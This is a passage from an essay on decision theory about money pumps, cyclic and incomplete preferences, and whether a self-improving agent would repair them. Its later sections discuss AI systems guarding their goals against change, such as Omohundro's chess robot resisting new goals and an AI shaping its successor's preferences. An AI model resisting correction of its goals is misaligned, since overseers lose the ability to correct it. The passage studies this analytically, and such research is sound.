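| People distinguishable from random choosers | 22.65% | 77.06% |

The consistency score in the table is the largest fraction e at which the record passes if an arrow is drawn only when the rejected basket cost at most e times what the person spent. The agent with the two baskets above would score 0.8. The two averages are almost the same, but the method could tell most people from random choosers only in the experiment, so a high score can come from a situation in which it is hard to score badly.

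People's consistency in grocery shopping also did not tend to go with consistency in choosing between gambles. An agent that finds no inconsistency in its grocery shopping has therefore learned little about whether its choices between gambles are consistent.

One way for an agent to tell a slip from a flaw in its preferences is to face the same choice several times, since only a flaw should recur. Experimenters can arrange this for language models, whose answers may vary from one run to the next. If an agent that can rewrite itself confuses the two, it might alter a sound preference to fit a mistake.

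### How a flawed agent can pass

Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. If it has chosen A over B and B over C but has never had to choose between A and C, its record of choices contains no inconsistency.

Shopping records often lack the choices that could expose an inconsistency. Suppose an agent has 10 to spend when the prices of two goods are (2, 1), and 30 to spend when they are (1, 2). On the second occasion it can afford everything it could afford on the first, but any purchase that uses up the second budget would have been too expensive on the first. The record can therefore show that the agent prefers its second purchase to its first, but never the reverse, so the agent passes the consistency test whatever it buys. Echenique and colleagues note that incomes in household surveys typically vary much more than prices, so few budgets cross and few people fail.

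Even when budgets cross, the data may not reveal inconsistent choices. To check how demanding a test their own data provided, Echenique and colleagues simulated households that divided their spending among the brands at random. On average, only three or four of the 494 simulated households failed the test, compared with 396 of the real ones. The researchers point out that random behaviour can come very close to rational behaviour, and that there is no agreed model of an irrational shopper to use instead.

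The test also misses some ways of losing money. Lanier and colleagues consider a shopper who buys one unit each of two goods at a price of 1 per unit, then two units of each at a price of 2 per unit. The record satisfies the generalized axiom, because the larger basket was too expensive the first time. Yet a trader willing to lose 2 in the first round would make 4 in the second. Lanier and colleagues don't regard this as a clear sign of irrationality, since people might want more of the goods at a certain time of year, such as a festival, whatever they cost.

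Changes of taste can also make a sound agent fail. If the agent in the worked example bought (4, 2) in winter and (2, 4) in summer, it might simply like the first good better in cold weather. Echenique and colleagues looked for such an effect with ice cream and found none. The index averaged 1.52% between summer and winter, lower than the 2.16% between winter and spring, which both have low demand for ice cream. But Chen and colleagues found signs of shifting tastes in their supermarket data. Customers favoured vegetables more in spring, and seemed to have different preferences at mealtimes than at other times of day. Someone with only the receipts cannot easily tell a shopper whose tastes change from one whose preferences conflict. The agent itself may know, if it can remember why it chose as it did.

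Omohundro wanted his self-improving system to consider every possible vulnerability, including those in choices it has never faced. A record of past choices can't reveal these. For example, a history of buying groceries includes no gambles, so it can't show whether the agent would violate Independence, as people do in the Allais paradox. If the purchases satisfy the generalized axiom, some utility function fits them, but this is a much weaker condition than maximizing expected utility.

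To go further, the agent would have to simulate choices by imagining menus and noting what it would take from each. The candidate would need only one more question, about A and C, to complete the circle. But 1,000 options already make 499,500 pairs, and an agent could build endless gambles from them. The simulation must also predict what the agent would really do. A candidate who imagines turning down C out of loyalty to the department, but then accepts it when the dean asks for a signature, will have recorded that preference backwards.

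### When are two options the same?

The test assumes that the agent can recognize an option it has met before. The candidate's preferences form a cycle only if contract A counts as the same outcome each time it appears. Suppose the candidate objects that contract A when the alternative is B (A₁) is a different outcome from contract A when the alternative is C (A₂). The preferences are now A₁ ≻ B ≻ C ≻ A₂, which is an ordinary ranking of four outcomes. Filipović (2024), in *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes*, points out that redescribing outcomes in this way can remove any cycle. An agent could also distinguish outcomes by the order of events, and treat "B offered after A" as a different outcome from "B".

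Redescription, taken to its limit, makes every record consistent. If the agent attaches the date and time to each option, no option appears twice, so no chain of arrows can return to its starting point. We can also construct a utility function that gives 1 to whatever the agent took on each occasion and 0 to whatever it turned down. The agent maximizes this function no matter what it does, so in this sense any behaviour fits some utility function, including that of the candidate who paid the dean $60 for nothing. But the function can't predict choices, because it has no scores for tomorrow's options until the agent has chosen among them.

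Some redescription is plainly right, so forbidding it altogether would be a mistake. Mamou (2018), in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*, retells Amartya Sen's example of a guest whose host offers two pieces of fruit and will eat the one that is left. The guest takes a big apple over an orange, and an orange over a small apple, but when offered both apples, politely takes the small one. The choices form a cycle only if we ignore the difference between eating a big apple and eating a big apple that one has greedily taken from a friend.

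The philosopher John Broome gives a similar example. Maurice would rather stay at home than visit Rome, because sightseeing bores him, and would rather visit Rome than go mountaineering, because mountains frighten him. But between mountaineering and staying at home, he chooses mountaineering, because staying at home would be cowardly. If we treat staying at home as a coward and merely staying at home as different options, his preferences no longer form a cycle.

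Filipović compares Maurice with Herb, an investor who cares only about returns. Herb prefers Fiat shares to Renault, Renault to Volkswagen, and Volkswagen to Fiat, because he hates the idea of buying certain shares when certain others are on offer. Splitting Fiat into "Fiat instead of Renault" and "Fiat instead of Volkswagen" makes his preferences consistent as easily as redescription does for Maurice. A useful limit on redescription would have to allow it for Maurice but not for Herb.

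Broome proposed counting two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. He also gave a version with the same effect, which lets the agent draw any distinctions it likes but requires it to be indifferent between outcomes that do not differ in such a way. If refusing the mountains really is cowardly, Maurice has good reason to distinguish between two ways of staying at home. Herb has no such reason, because it makes no difference to his return which company's shares he turned down.

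Many decision theorists follow David Hume in holding that no preference is irrational by itself, and that only combinations of preferences can be. Broome himself stressed in *Can a Humean be moderate?* (1993) that this limit conflicts with their view, because his rule requires judging single preferences, such as whether it makes sense to care which shares one has turned down. He concluded that Humeans must either accept such judgements or admit that consistency rules out no pattern of actual choices.

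Filipović objects that the limit is also hard to apply. Suppose Maurice is not worried about cowardice, but would feel silly turning down a mountain trip and then watching a documentary about mountains at home. If feeling silly is a good enough reason to distinguish the outcomes, it is hard to see why Herb's hatred is not. If it isn't, Maurice can fairly ask why he should ignore something that matters to him. It doesn't help much to say that the feeling counts if it changes how good the outcome is, because whether it does is the point in dispute.

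James Dreier tried to avoid outside judgements by asking about choices that could never take place. Maurice's new ranking puts staying at home without cowardice above Rome, and Rome above mountaineering. Transitivity requires him to prefer staying at home without cowardice to mountaineering. Nobody can offer him that choice, since for him turning down the mountains makes staying at home cowardly. But he can imagine the choice, and if he would still choose the mountains, his preferences are inconsistent after all.

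Dreier's proposal restores some content to the axiom, and a machine that can simulate choices could try it. Filipović replies that Herb might pass the test too, if he really does prefer "Fiat instead of Renault" to Volkswagen, and that his preferences would still look just as circular. Mamou makes the opposite objection, that people with good reasons can fail the test. He imagines a woman who has the same cyclic preferences as Maurice but stays at home because Rome makes her homesick when she knows she could have stayed. Asking her about two ways of staying at home would not reveal this reason, because Rome is the option that changes for her.

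Mamou thinks decision theory presupposes a description containing everything that matters to the agent. Judging whether a description is good then requires a separate theory, which nobody has yet worked out. Filipović answers that this alone does not exclude Herb, because the rejected shares matter a great deal to him. He suspects that any limit based on the agent's own concerns will allow too much, and that any other limit will need a theory of which concerns are legitimate. He would rather give up fine distinctions between outcomes and accept that transitivity is required only in some domains.

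Which concerns are legitimate matters less for predicting what an agent will do than for judging it. A machine may respond to differences that no philosopher would defend, and its choices will then look cyclic to anyone whose description omits those differences, but not to the machine. But the machine cannot tell from its choice record alone which description is right, because every record fits many descriptions. It also needs some independent knowledge of what it cares about.

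That knowledge also limits how far an agent can excuse a loss by redescription. A candidate who really values a professorship more for having twice given it up got something for the $60, but one who only wanted the job and the money got nothing for it, however they relabel the contracts afterwards.

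## Can an agent stop the losses without changing its preferences?

An agent that discovers its preferences are cyclic can stop the sure loss without changing them, by adopting a rule that blocks the exploit. If such a rule works well enough and takes little effort to follow, the agent can reach the fourth step of Omohundro's argument, the decision to repair, and reasonably decide against it.

### Refusing anything worse than what one gave up

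One rule is never to take an option you like less than one you have already given up. In the dean's office, the candidate pays $20 to exchange contract A for C. The dean then offers B for another $20. The candidate prefers B to C but refuses, because they like B less than A, which they have already given up. They have paid $20 for a trade they wanted, and the dean cannot get them to complete the cycle, however many offers he makes.

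The rule has a drawback even here, because it leaves the candidate with C when they would rather have B. The result also depends on what they started with. Starting with A leads to C, starting with B leads to A, and starting with C leads to B.

Elliott Thornley (EJT), the philosopher who objected that no theorem links the axioms to losses, proposed a rule like this in *There are no coherence theorems* for agents whose preferences have gaps but no cycles. Under the rule, an agent that has turned down an option never chooses anything it likes less than that option. Suppose an agent cannot compare a Fabergé egg with a long-lost wedding album, and adding or subtracting a dollar does not change that. Without the rule, it might trade the egg for the album, and then the album for the same egg minus a dollar. The rule prevents the second trade, because the agent has already turned down the egg and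 likes the egg minus a dollar less. Keeping the album goes against none of its preferences, since it did not prefer the egg minus a dollar to the album.

EJT proved that the rule never makes such an agent act against a preference, provided that its strict preferences are transitive, it knows the offers in advance and it reasons backward. Suppose the rule forbids one option because the agent likes it less than X, which it turned down earlier, and the only alternative is something it likes even less. By transitivity, the agent likes both options less than X, so it would have foreseen this and taken X. The proof does not cover the dean's candidate, whose strict preferences are not transitive. They like B less than A and C less than B, but they do not like C less than A. Exchanging A for C therefore made sense, but the rule now forbids B because they turned down A, so they must keep C even though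 they prefer B.

The rule's effect also depends on what counts as giving up an option. In the Upfront Money Pump, the candidate holds A throughout and can pay $20 at once to avoid being offered B and then C. If the rule covers only contracts the candidate has held and traded away, it never applies, and the candidate still pays the $20.

EJT's wording is broader, because it covers any option the agent has turned down. A candidate who reached the third offer would have turned down B, which they prefer to C, so they could not take C and would keep A. Knowing this, they refuse B at the second offer, because refusing it leads to A. At the first offer they can therefore expect to keep A without paying, so they keep their $20.

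But under the broader version, an agent with cyclic preferences can have no permitted choice. In the original routine, the candidate holds C and has just refused B. If the dean offers A for $20, the candidate cannot accept, because they once turned down A without the fee. They cannot keep C either, because they turned down B and prefer B to C. The broader version therefore needs a further clause, such as permission to keep whatever the agent already holds. This clause does no harm in the Upfront Money Pump, where the agent already holds A.

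A reader of EJT's article pointed out that the rule can also block good trades. Suppose the candidate turns down contract A for a better post that depends on a grant, and the grant falls through. The dean then offers A again at $20 less. The candidate would gladly accept, but the rule forbids it because they turned down A at the full salary. EJT agreed and limited the rule to cases in which no uncertainty has been resolved in the meantime. Taken literally, this limit would let the dean disable the rule by tossing a coin between offers, so the agent must also judge which news is relevant.

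The rule fails if the agent forgets what it has traded away. A candidate who forgets having held A will accept B, and then pay to get A back. With three contracts, the candidate only needs to remember the last one traded away. In a longer cycle, where the candidate has preferences only between neighbouring contracts, they must remember the first contract until the dean offers the last exchange. Another of EJT's readers asked whether an agent might have better uses for the memory.

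If the dean puts all three contracts on the desk at once, the candidate has not yet turned anything down, so neither the rule nor their preferences settle the choice. They have to pick on some other ground, perhaps at random. This is awkward, but it does not make them lose anything they could have kept for free.

### Making a plan and keeping to it

Resolute choice, an approach developed by the philosopher Edward McClennen, means following one's plan even when one would choose differently without it. In the Upfront Money Pump, a resolute candidate plans to refuse all three offers, does so, and keeps A for free.

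To make a good plan, the candidate must know roughly what the dean will offer. Their preferences do not identify a best plan, but the candidate can rule out paying $20 for A, which is clearly worse than keeping it for free, and choose one of the others. They must then remember the plan. In the original routine, a candidate who planned to stop at C and forgot would accept the next two exchanges and finish $60 poorer. A plan can also be too rigid. If the dean unexpectedly offered something better than all three contracts, a candidate determined to refuse everything would miss it.

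Gustafsson finds six accounts in the literature of why a resolute agent sticks to its plan. He rejects each as a reply to money-pump arguments.

| What keeps the candidate to the plan | Gustafsson's main objection |
|---|---|
| They follow it against their own preference | It is irrational to choose what one likes less, all things considered |
| Adopting the plan changes their preferences | They had to give up the preferences they were defending |
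| Adopting the plan makes them unable to deviate | People who have made a plan can still break it |
| They have a second-order preference for being steadfast | This belongs among their ordinary preferences, which should already cover everything they care about |
| They care whether an outcome came about by keeping to the plan | Having made a plan is not in itself a reason to keep it |
| They follow it unless they prefer to deviate | This does not stop the Upfront Money Pump, where they do prefer to deviate |

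On the first and simplest account, the candidate keeps A at the third offer although they prefer C. The philosopher David Gauthier defended such choices on the ground that the agent does better by following the plan than it would have done by never adopting it. Without the plan, the candidate would have paid $20 at the start. Gustafsson replies, as Michael Bratman did before him, that this was a good reason to adopt the plan but is no longer a reason to follow it. By the third offer, the candidate has already saved the $20 and only has to choose between A and C.

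Gustafsson has another objection to plans that change an agent's preferences or restrict its later choices. Adopting such a plan is an extra option that the original pump does not include, like Odysseus's option of having himself tied to the mast before sailing past the Sirens. If we add this option, we can also attach a cost to it. If the cost is high enough, the agent will prefer not to use the option and will face the original pump again.

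These objections are stronger as arguments about rationality than as predictions. A real dean has no obvious way to charge the candidate for making up their mind. The objection that people can still break their plans is based on how people plan, but a machine that can edit its own program might be able to make a plan unbreakable.

EJT makes a similar point about Gustafsson's assumption that only the options an agent can still reach should affect whether a choice is rational. To predict what advanced systems will do, we would instead need to assume that their choices will in fact ignore the options they have passed up. Any system that follows the refusal rule does take those options into account, and systems have a reason to follow the rule because it helps them avoid losses.

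An agent may have other uses for resolve. One of EJT's readers mentions Parfit's hitchhiker, in which a driver will rescue a traveller stranded in the desert only if convinced that the traveller will pay after they reach town, when he no longer needs the driver. An agent that can bind itself to pay gets the lift. If it acquired that ability for such cases, it could also use it against the dean with little extra effort.

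The philosopher Arif Ahmed proposed a rule, self-regulation, that requires foresight but no memory of a plan. Where possible, the agent avoids any option that might lead through acceptable choices to a result it would not have picked from the full list of results. The candidate would not pick "A for $20" from a list that also contained A for free, so they refuse the first offer in the Upfront Money Pump. Gustafsson argues that this refusal is irrational, because the candidate can foresee ending up with B, which they like less. Ahmed replies that the agent still avoids exploitation. Gustafsson finds this reply irrelevant to his question about rationality, but it is relevant to whether the agent has a reason to rewrite itself.

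Gustafsson also designed a pump that defeats self-regulation. In the dean's office, the candidate could be about to receive one of the three contracts, which the dean will draw at random. Before the draw, the candidate can pay him $20 to make no further offers. If they refuse, he will wait for the result and then offer them, for $40, the contract they prefer to the one they drew. They will accept whichever contract they drew. Both choices therefore give them an equal chance of ending up with A, B or C, but refusing to pay costs them $40 and paying costs only $20. So they pay, although they could have had the draw for nothing by refusing both offers. Self-regulation doesn't prevent this because it requires the agent to avoid bad options only where it can, and here paying and refusing to pay both lead to something worse than the free draw.

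EJT's amended refusal rule fails here too, because the draw resolves some uncertainty and the rule then no longer applies to the candidate. A resolute candidate who plans to refuse every exchange after the draw keeps their money, but has to turn down a contract they prefer.

### Letting the past count

An agent might avoid a loss without going against its preferences if those preferences depended on the risks it has already run and the options it has passed up. Gustafsson discusses a 1989 example from the economist Mark Machina. A mother has one treat and two children, Abigail and Benjamin. She does not mind which child gets it, but she would rather toss a coin than simply choose. The coin comes up heads, for Abigail, and the mother now prefers to give her the treat because Benjamin has had his chance. If only the options still open mattered to the mother, she would face the same choice as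 before and would want to toss again.

The same idea could help someone with the preferences of the Allais paradox. Suppose they first face an 89% chance of getting nothing. If they avoid that, they can choose between $1 million for certain and a 10/11 chance of $5 million. Beforehand they plan to gamble, because they prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. Once they reach the choice, the certain $1 million may tempt them, and an exploiter who foresaw this could try to profit from the change of mind. If they still take into account the risk they have already run, they will gamble as planned.

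Gustafsson thinks the mother is rational but explains her preference differently. She cares about fairness, and Abigail getting the treat fairly is a different outcome from Abigail getting it unfairly. Once we describe the outcomes properly, the mother's preference depends only on the options she still has.

Gustafsson is less sympathetic to the candidate who dislikes being exploited. If the dean charges only for the last exchange in his routine, this dislike leads the candidate to keep B rather than pay $20 to get A back. Gustafsson objects that the candidate can no longer have A for free whatever they do, so the loss of that option is a sunk cost and should not affect the choice.

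This dislike can also leave the candidate worse off. Once they have refused the first offer in the Upfront Money Pump, nobody can pump them, so they follow their ordinary preferences and exchange A for B at the second offer. They save $20 but end up with a contract they would happily have paid $20 to avoid. A preference for keeping to a plan would serve them better, because it would also lead them to refuse the later offers and keep A.

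Preferences of this kind don't help an agent that has forgotten the relevant past. They also don't help when the dean offers all three contracts at once, because there is no history yet and the candidate's preferences among A, B and C still form a cycle.

### A rule for agents with gaps in their preferences

An agent with incomplete preferences can make trades that leave it worse off even though its preferences don't require them, as the owner of the egg might. John Wentworth suggested that such an agent could trade only when it strictly prefers what it would get to what it has, which requires no memory. But EJT points out that this rule can make the agent miss a gain. Suppose someone offers the agent an album for its egg, and will then offer an egg plus a dollar for the album. The agent never makes the first trade, because it does not prefer the album, so it misses the dollar. The rule also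 doesn't help the dean's candidate, who strictly prefers each new contract to the last.

Wentworth once held that an agent that refuses to swap an anchovy pizza for a mushroom one, or the reverse, need not be doing anything wrong by its own standards. He withdrew this view in *Why Not Subagents?*, which argues that incomplete preferences lead agents to pass over strategies they would prefer. Sami Petersen's *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* responds with a rule called Dynamic Strong Maximality.

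At each choice, the agent lists the plans still open to it and narrows them down in two stages.

1. It rejects every plan that it likes less than another on the list. If it considers some remaining plan exactly as good as a rejected one, it rejects that as well.
2. Among the plans that are left, it rejects any that it liked less than another acceptable plan at an earlier point.

Suppose the egg's owner has the album and can exchange it for the egg minus a dollar. The first stage rules out neither option. The second rules out the exchange, because the agent could have kept the egg and the dollar at the start. If the last offer is instead the egg plus a dollar, the agent rejects the plan of keeping the plain egg at the start. It may end up with either the album or the egg plus a dollar, since it still has no preference between them.

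The second stage chooses only among plans that the first left open, so the agent never acts against a preference. Petersen proved that an agent using the rule never follows a plan it liked less than another available plan. The result holds for an agent that makes a new plan at every step, as long as the probability of an event does not depend on what the agent plans to do afterwards. It also holds, without that restriction, for an agent that reasons backward.

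The agent needs to remember which plans it had earlier. If it forgets, only the first stage still works, and the owner of the egg can again lose a dollar. The agent has no difficulty when all the options are offered at once, because the first stage alone rules out any option it likes less than another.

The proofs assume that the agent's preferences contain no cycles like the candidate's. With A, B and C all available, the first stage of Petersen's rule would reject all three contracts. The rule therefore protects an agent with gaps in its preferences but not one with cycles.

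### Limits on what the agent will pay or repeat

An agent could also adopt a limit that mostly ignores its preferences. The table shows what the candidate ends up with under three such limits. The original routine is the one that charges $20 for every exchange.

| Limit | Original routine | Upfront Money Pump | What they must remember |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spend no more than $40 in total | B and $40 less | A and $20 less | How much they have spent |
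| Pay no more than $10 at a time | A | B | Nothing |
| Never buy back a contract | B and $40 less | A and $20 less | Every contract they have traded away |

The spending cap and the ban on buying back both stop the original routine one exchange too late. By then, the candidate has paid $40 to move from A to B, although they prefer A. The refusal rule would have stopped them at C, which they prefer to A even after paying $20. In the Upfront Money Pump, neither the cap nor the ban prevents the $20 payment, because it is below the cap and the candidate never trades A away.

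The $10 limit does better in the original routine, but it also stops the candidate from paying $20 for C, which would raise their salary by $1,000 a year. The dean can also avoid the limit by charging $5 an exchange, which makes him $15 on each circuit and $60 after four. A limit of zero would stop direct payments, but Gustafsson notes that an exploiter can also take payment as a small chance of a loss. In the Upfront Money Pump, the limit saves $20 and leaves the candidate with B, just as the dislike of being pumped did.

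A ban on buying back also requires the candidate to recognize the contract. If the dean changes the job title slightly, the candidate has to decide whether this is the post they gave up. And the ban prevents them from taking the post back even if they were wrong to give it up or their circumstances have changed.

A spending cap needs no comparisons or predictions. It limits the total loss even if the agent hasn't found the flaw in its preferences or noticed that somebody is exploiting it. But a cap that resets every year allows a new loss every year, while a permanent one eventually blocks good purchases too. Refusing all trades is the extreme case. As one of EJT's readers observed, it prevents money pumps even for an agent with cyclic preferences, but the agent gives up every gain from trade.

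None of these limits helps the candidate choose when all three contracts are available at once for free. How much an agent loses by following a rule, compared with changing its preferences, depends on how often it gets good offers that the rule would block.

### Is following a rule a change of preference?

On the behavioural reading of preference, a rule that the agent always follows looks much like a preference. Because of the rule, a candidate who has given up A and can now have either B or C will always choose C, when they would otherwise have chosen B.

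Charlie Steiner raised a similar worry in the discussion of EJT's article. He argued that an agent that stays consistent with its past choices may have gaps in its preferences internally, but after enough experience it will look from the outside as if it had none. Another reader added that only outward behaviour matters, because that is what decision theory is about.

The candidate's choices give this view some support. Someone who began with A has chosen C over A and C over B. A stable ranking with C at the top would produce the same choices, so they pass the revealed preference test even though the candidate's preferences are still cyclic.

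The difference appears only when we compare several histories. Suppose three candidates have the same cyclic preferences and the same refusal rule, but one starts with contract A, another with B and the third with C. The dean first offers each of them the contract they prefer to their own, then the remaining one. They finish with C, A and B respectively. If all three had the same coherent ranking of the contracts, they would all finish with the same one. The rule has therefore made each candidate's record consistent without giving the candidates a single ranking.

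Against the view that only behaviour matters, EJT argues that we cannot predict whether an agent will change until we know what its preferences are about. Suppose an agent pays to exchange vanilla ice cream for strawberry, strawberry for chocolate, and chocolate for vanilla. If it cares about flavours, it is wasting money and has a reason to stop. If it cares about the sequence of trades, it may be getting exactly what it wants. Redescribing the outcomes could likewise make a rule-following candidate count as coherent, but if they care about the job and the money, the rule is something separate that they have added.

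If an agent's preferences have gaps, a rule that stops the losses may gradually fill them in. The discussion under EJT's article includes the concession that, after a wide enough variety of choices, an agent following the refusal rule must act as if its preferences were complete. This could take a very long time or never happen.

Petersen argues that the effect is limited under his rule. He imagines a mule that is both hungry and thirsty and cannot compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water. Once it sets off towards the hay, we can predict where it will stop, but this does not show that it prefers hay, since it could just as well have set off towards the water. He also proved that when agents meet offers they had not considered, the rule fills in no gaps if the later choices involve no new options. If they do, the number of options that the agent cannot compare with one another limits how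 many gaps the rule can fill, however many choices follow.

The dean's candidate is protected only while the rule works. If they forget what they have given up, or fail to recognize contract A under a new title, they will start paying to go through the cycle again. A candidate who has repaired their preferences, and so no longer prefers C to A, could forget everything and still have no cycle for the dean to exploit.

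## Which preference would the agent give up?

The dean could not exploit a candidate who stopped preferring C to A, but changing either of the other two preferences would also break the cycle. The cycle doesn't determine which preference the candidate should give up, and the job the candidate ends up wanting most depends on which one changes.

Suppose the candidate tries to put a yearly dollar value on rank. Let r be the value of being a full professor instead of an associate professor, and s the value of being an associate instead of an assistant. The contracts pay $5,000, $5,500 and $6,000, so the three preferences require

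r > 500, s > 500 and r + s < 1,000.

No pair of numbers meets all three conditions, but many pairs meet any given two. The table shows what happens if the candidate reverses one preference and keeps the others. The last column gives the result of the dean's original routine, at $20 an exchange.

| Preference reversed | New ranking | Values that would fit | New exchange they would pay for | Result of the dean's routine |
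|---|---|---|---|---|
| C over A | A, B, C | r = 600, s = 600 | C for A | A, nothing paid |
| A over B | B, C, A | r = 300, s = 600 | A for B | B, $40 paid |
| B over C | C, A, B | r = 600, s = 300 | B for C | C, $20 paid |

Three contracts can be strictly ranked in six ways. The three rankings missing from the table each reverse two of the candidate's preferences, so a rule of changing as little as possible would exclude them, though such a rule can take a great deal of computation to apply when there are many options. One of the excluded rankings is C, B, A, which is the ranking of someone who cares only about pay. Someone who cares only about rank has the ranking A, B, C, which needs just one reversal. Needing fewer reversals does not seem to be a reason to care about rank rather than pay.

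The candidate could also drop a preference without reversing it. Suppose they keep A ≻ B and B ≻ C but can no longer compare A with C. This removes the cycle but still violates Transitivity, which requires them to prefer A to C. Because they lack that preference, they could accept a free exchange of A for C, after which they would pay $20 for B and another $20 to get A back. To rule this out without an extra rule, they have to prefer A to C.

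### A successor that pays for the wrong thing

Bales argues that an agent with cyclic preferences has a reason not to make such a repair. He imagines an AI system that has the same cyclic preferences as the candidate and can change the algorithms or data used to train its successor. A successor with transitive preferences must lack at least one of those preferences. Suppose it prefers A to C. It will then be willing to pay to get A instead of C. The original system prefers C to A, so from its point of view the successor would be paying to make things worse.

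The same holds in the dean's office. A candidate who holds C and adopts the first repair will pay $20 for A. By their current preferences, they will have lost both the money and the better contract. The other two repairs have the same drawback, each for a different pair of contracts.

This drawback has to be weighed against the harm of leaving the cycle alone. A repaired candidate makes the unwanted exchange once and then stops, while an unrepaired one may keep paying for as long as the dean makes offers. Bales treats the successor's unwanted payments as one of several drawbacks of coherence, along with the computation it takes and the other improvements an agent could have made with the same effort. He thinks that together these drawbacks plausibly outweigh the benefits, but he does not quantify either.

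He also requires that the agent care about outcomes in the same way whoever brings them about. A system that cared only about its own purchases would have no reason to mind what its successor bought. This condition matters less when an agent modifies itself, because it spends its own money and is itself bound by the contract. The argument then fails only for an agent that doesn't care what its later self ends up with, and such an agent would also have little reason to prevent that self's losses.

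### When the choice of repair runs in a circle

The candidate might compare the repairs by their results. In the dean's original routine, the three repairs lead to A with nothing paid, C with $20 paid, and B with $40 paid. The candidate accepted the dean's first two trades, so they prefer C with $20 paid to A with nothing paid, and B with $40 paid to C with $20 paid. But they then paid again to trade B for A, so they must also prefer A with nothing paid to B with $40 paid. Their preferences among the repairs form the same cycle as their preferences among the contracts.

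This creates a new way to exploit them. A candidate who planned to adopt the first repair would pay a little to switch to the third, a little more to switch to the second, and more again to return to the first. They could repeat this cycle until they ran out of money, before making any of the repairs.

The problem is easier to see in a group. Omohundro remarked that irrationality in a whole system often comes from conflict between parts that are each rational, and Bales gives an example of how this can happen. Alice, Bob and Carol sit on a company board that decides by majority vote. Alice and Bob prefer X to Y, Bob and Carol prefer Y to Z, and Carol and Alice prefer Z to X. If each member has transitive preferences, their rankings must be:

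- Alice: Z, X, Y
- Bob: X, Y, Z
- Carol: Y, Z, X

The board as a whole has cyclic preferences, and reversing any one of the three would remove the cycle. Each reversal would give the board exactly the ranking of one member, so the smallest change that makes the board coherent also puts that member in charge.

A vote won't settle who should be in charge. If the members judge each other by the option they would choose, Alice and Bob would prefer Bob to Carol, Bob and Carol would prefer Carol to Alice, and Carol and Alice would prefer Alice to Bob. Bales uses the board to show that successful institutions can remain exploitable, presumably because the danger is small or because majority voting has other benefits. The members may also be unable to agree on a replacement.

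### Ways to break the deadlock

Every repair prevents an endless series of losses, so any repair is better than none if the losses would otherwise go on for long enough. After a single circuit, however, an unrepaired candidate has A and has paid $60. The second repair would have left them with B and $40 paid, which they like less, since they paid the last $20 to trade B for A. They would wish they had adopted that repair only after enough further circuits. Even when all three repairs are better than none, the candidate still has to choose one.

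Strength of preference can break the tie. Suppose the candidate would pay at most $400 to have A instead of B, $300 to have B instead of C, and $50 to have C instead of A. The last preference is the obvious one to give up. Giving it up also keeps Bales's cost low. Each time the later candidate takes A over C, the present candidate counts a loss of $50, plus whatever the later one paid for the exchange. If the candidate reversed the preference for A over B instead, the $50 would become $400 each time the later candidate took B over A.

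How often the agent expects to face each choice also matters. If it expected to choose between A and C ten times as often as between A and B, the small losses would add up to $500, and it might do better to give up the stronger preference. The method also requires the three strengths to differ, but in the original story we know only that each preference is worth at least $20.

The candidate may instead have a preference about what kind of person to be. Someone who is a little ashamed of putting money before rank has a reason to give up C ≻ A, even if it is the strongest of the three preferences. Such higher-order preferences can determine which preference to give up, provided they don't conflict with each other. They don't help a candidate who judges each future self only by the job it would get, because the candidate's preferences among future selves then form the same cycle.

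The candidate could also choose a repair by drawing lots. They would have to adopt the result immediately, because they would prefer some other repair to whichever one came up. During any delay, the dean could sell them that other repair, much as he could sell them a better contract after the random draw in Gustafsson's pump.

Finally, the candidate could become indifferent among all three contracts, which amounts to valuing each step in rank at exactly $500. This removes the cycle without favouring any contract, but it gives up three preferences when giving up one would be enough. The later candidate would still take a raise but would never pay the dean for an exchange. Bales's complaint therefore loses some of its force, since the later candidate would never pay for a contract that the present one likes less. But they might still accept such a contract for free, and they would no longer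 pay for the exchanges the present candidate wants.

Each of these methods can work for some agents, but each relies on something beyond the three preferences that make up the cycle. So two agents with the same cycle could repair it in different ways.

### Why protect a goal that needs repair?

Omohundro predicts that agents will remove their irrationalities but also guard their goals. In *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), he calls the utility function the most precious part of a system and gives the example of a robot whose only goal is to win chess games. The robot would resist being made to value checkers as well, because it would then play less chess.

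The robot's reason looks very much like Bales's. The robot judges its future behaviour by its present goal, and a later version with a different goal would do worse by that standard. The candidate who prefers C to A can say the same about a later self who prefers A to C. If this reasoning gives the chess robot a good reason not to switch to checkers, it seems to give the candidate a good reason not to repair the cycle.

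The two claims are compatible if the agent first becomes coherent and then starts to protect its coherent preferences. Omohundro suggested something like this in his November 2007 talk, where he said that "once it is rational" a system has a utility function that it uses to decide whether to take an action, and that changing the function would be terrible as judged by that same function. An agent with cyclic preferences has no such function to use or protect.

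However, an agent has a motive to protect its goals even before it has an explicit utility function. In his March 2008 lecture, Omohundro warned that a modification that subtly changed a system's goals could make it behave badly, by its current standards, for its entire future. He concluded that the system would want to study itself carefully before changing anything, and he had in mind systems whose goals might still be implicit in their code.

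It seems more likely that an incoherent agent would protect some of its preferences and not others. The dean's candidate prefers $5,100 to $5,000 for the same post, and none of the repairs in the table changes that preference. The candidate has a clear reason to reject any modification that would reverse it. But the candidate's preferences conflict over what to do about the cycle itself, so whether the candidate repairs it at all depends on the stakes.

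Omohundro allows that agents will sometimes change coherent goals. A very poor system might accept payment to promote a marketer's products, and a defeated military system might give up some of its goals to avoid destruction. Repair could be a similar bargain, in which the candidate gives up one preference to stop the dean from taking their savings. But the poor system can use its existing utility function to check that the deal is worthwhile, whereas the candidate can check that a repair saves money and still prefer another repair.

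Omohundro (2013) describes rational systems as "a kind of attracting surface" for systems that improve themselves. Agents with different utility functions can all be on that surface. Which utility function an agent ends up with after repairing its preferences may depend on an accident, such as which contract it held when it noticed the flaw. The agent would then protect the result as firmly as if it had wanted it all along. Omohundro warned in 2007 that if people do not choose the utility functions of such systems, the systems will choose their own. An agent with cyclic preferences may have to make that choice without a clear standard.

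### Is it irrational to give up a goal?

The conflict would be less serious if rational agents had no need to protect their goals. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that they have no such need. They dispute the part of the instrumental convergence thesis that concerns goal preservation. The thesis holds that agents with very different ultimate goals will pursue many of the same subgoals, including goal preservation, because these are useful for almost any ultimate goal.

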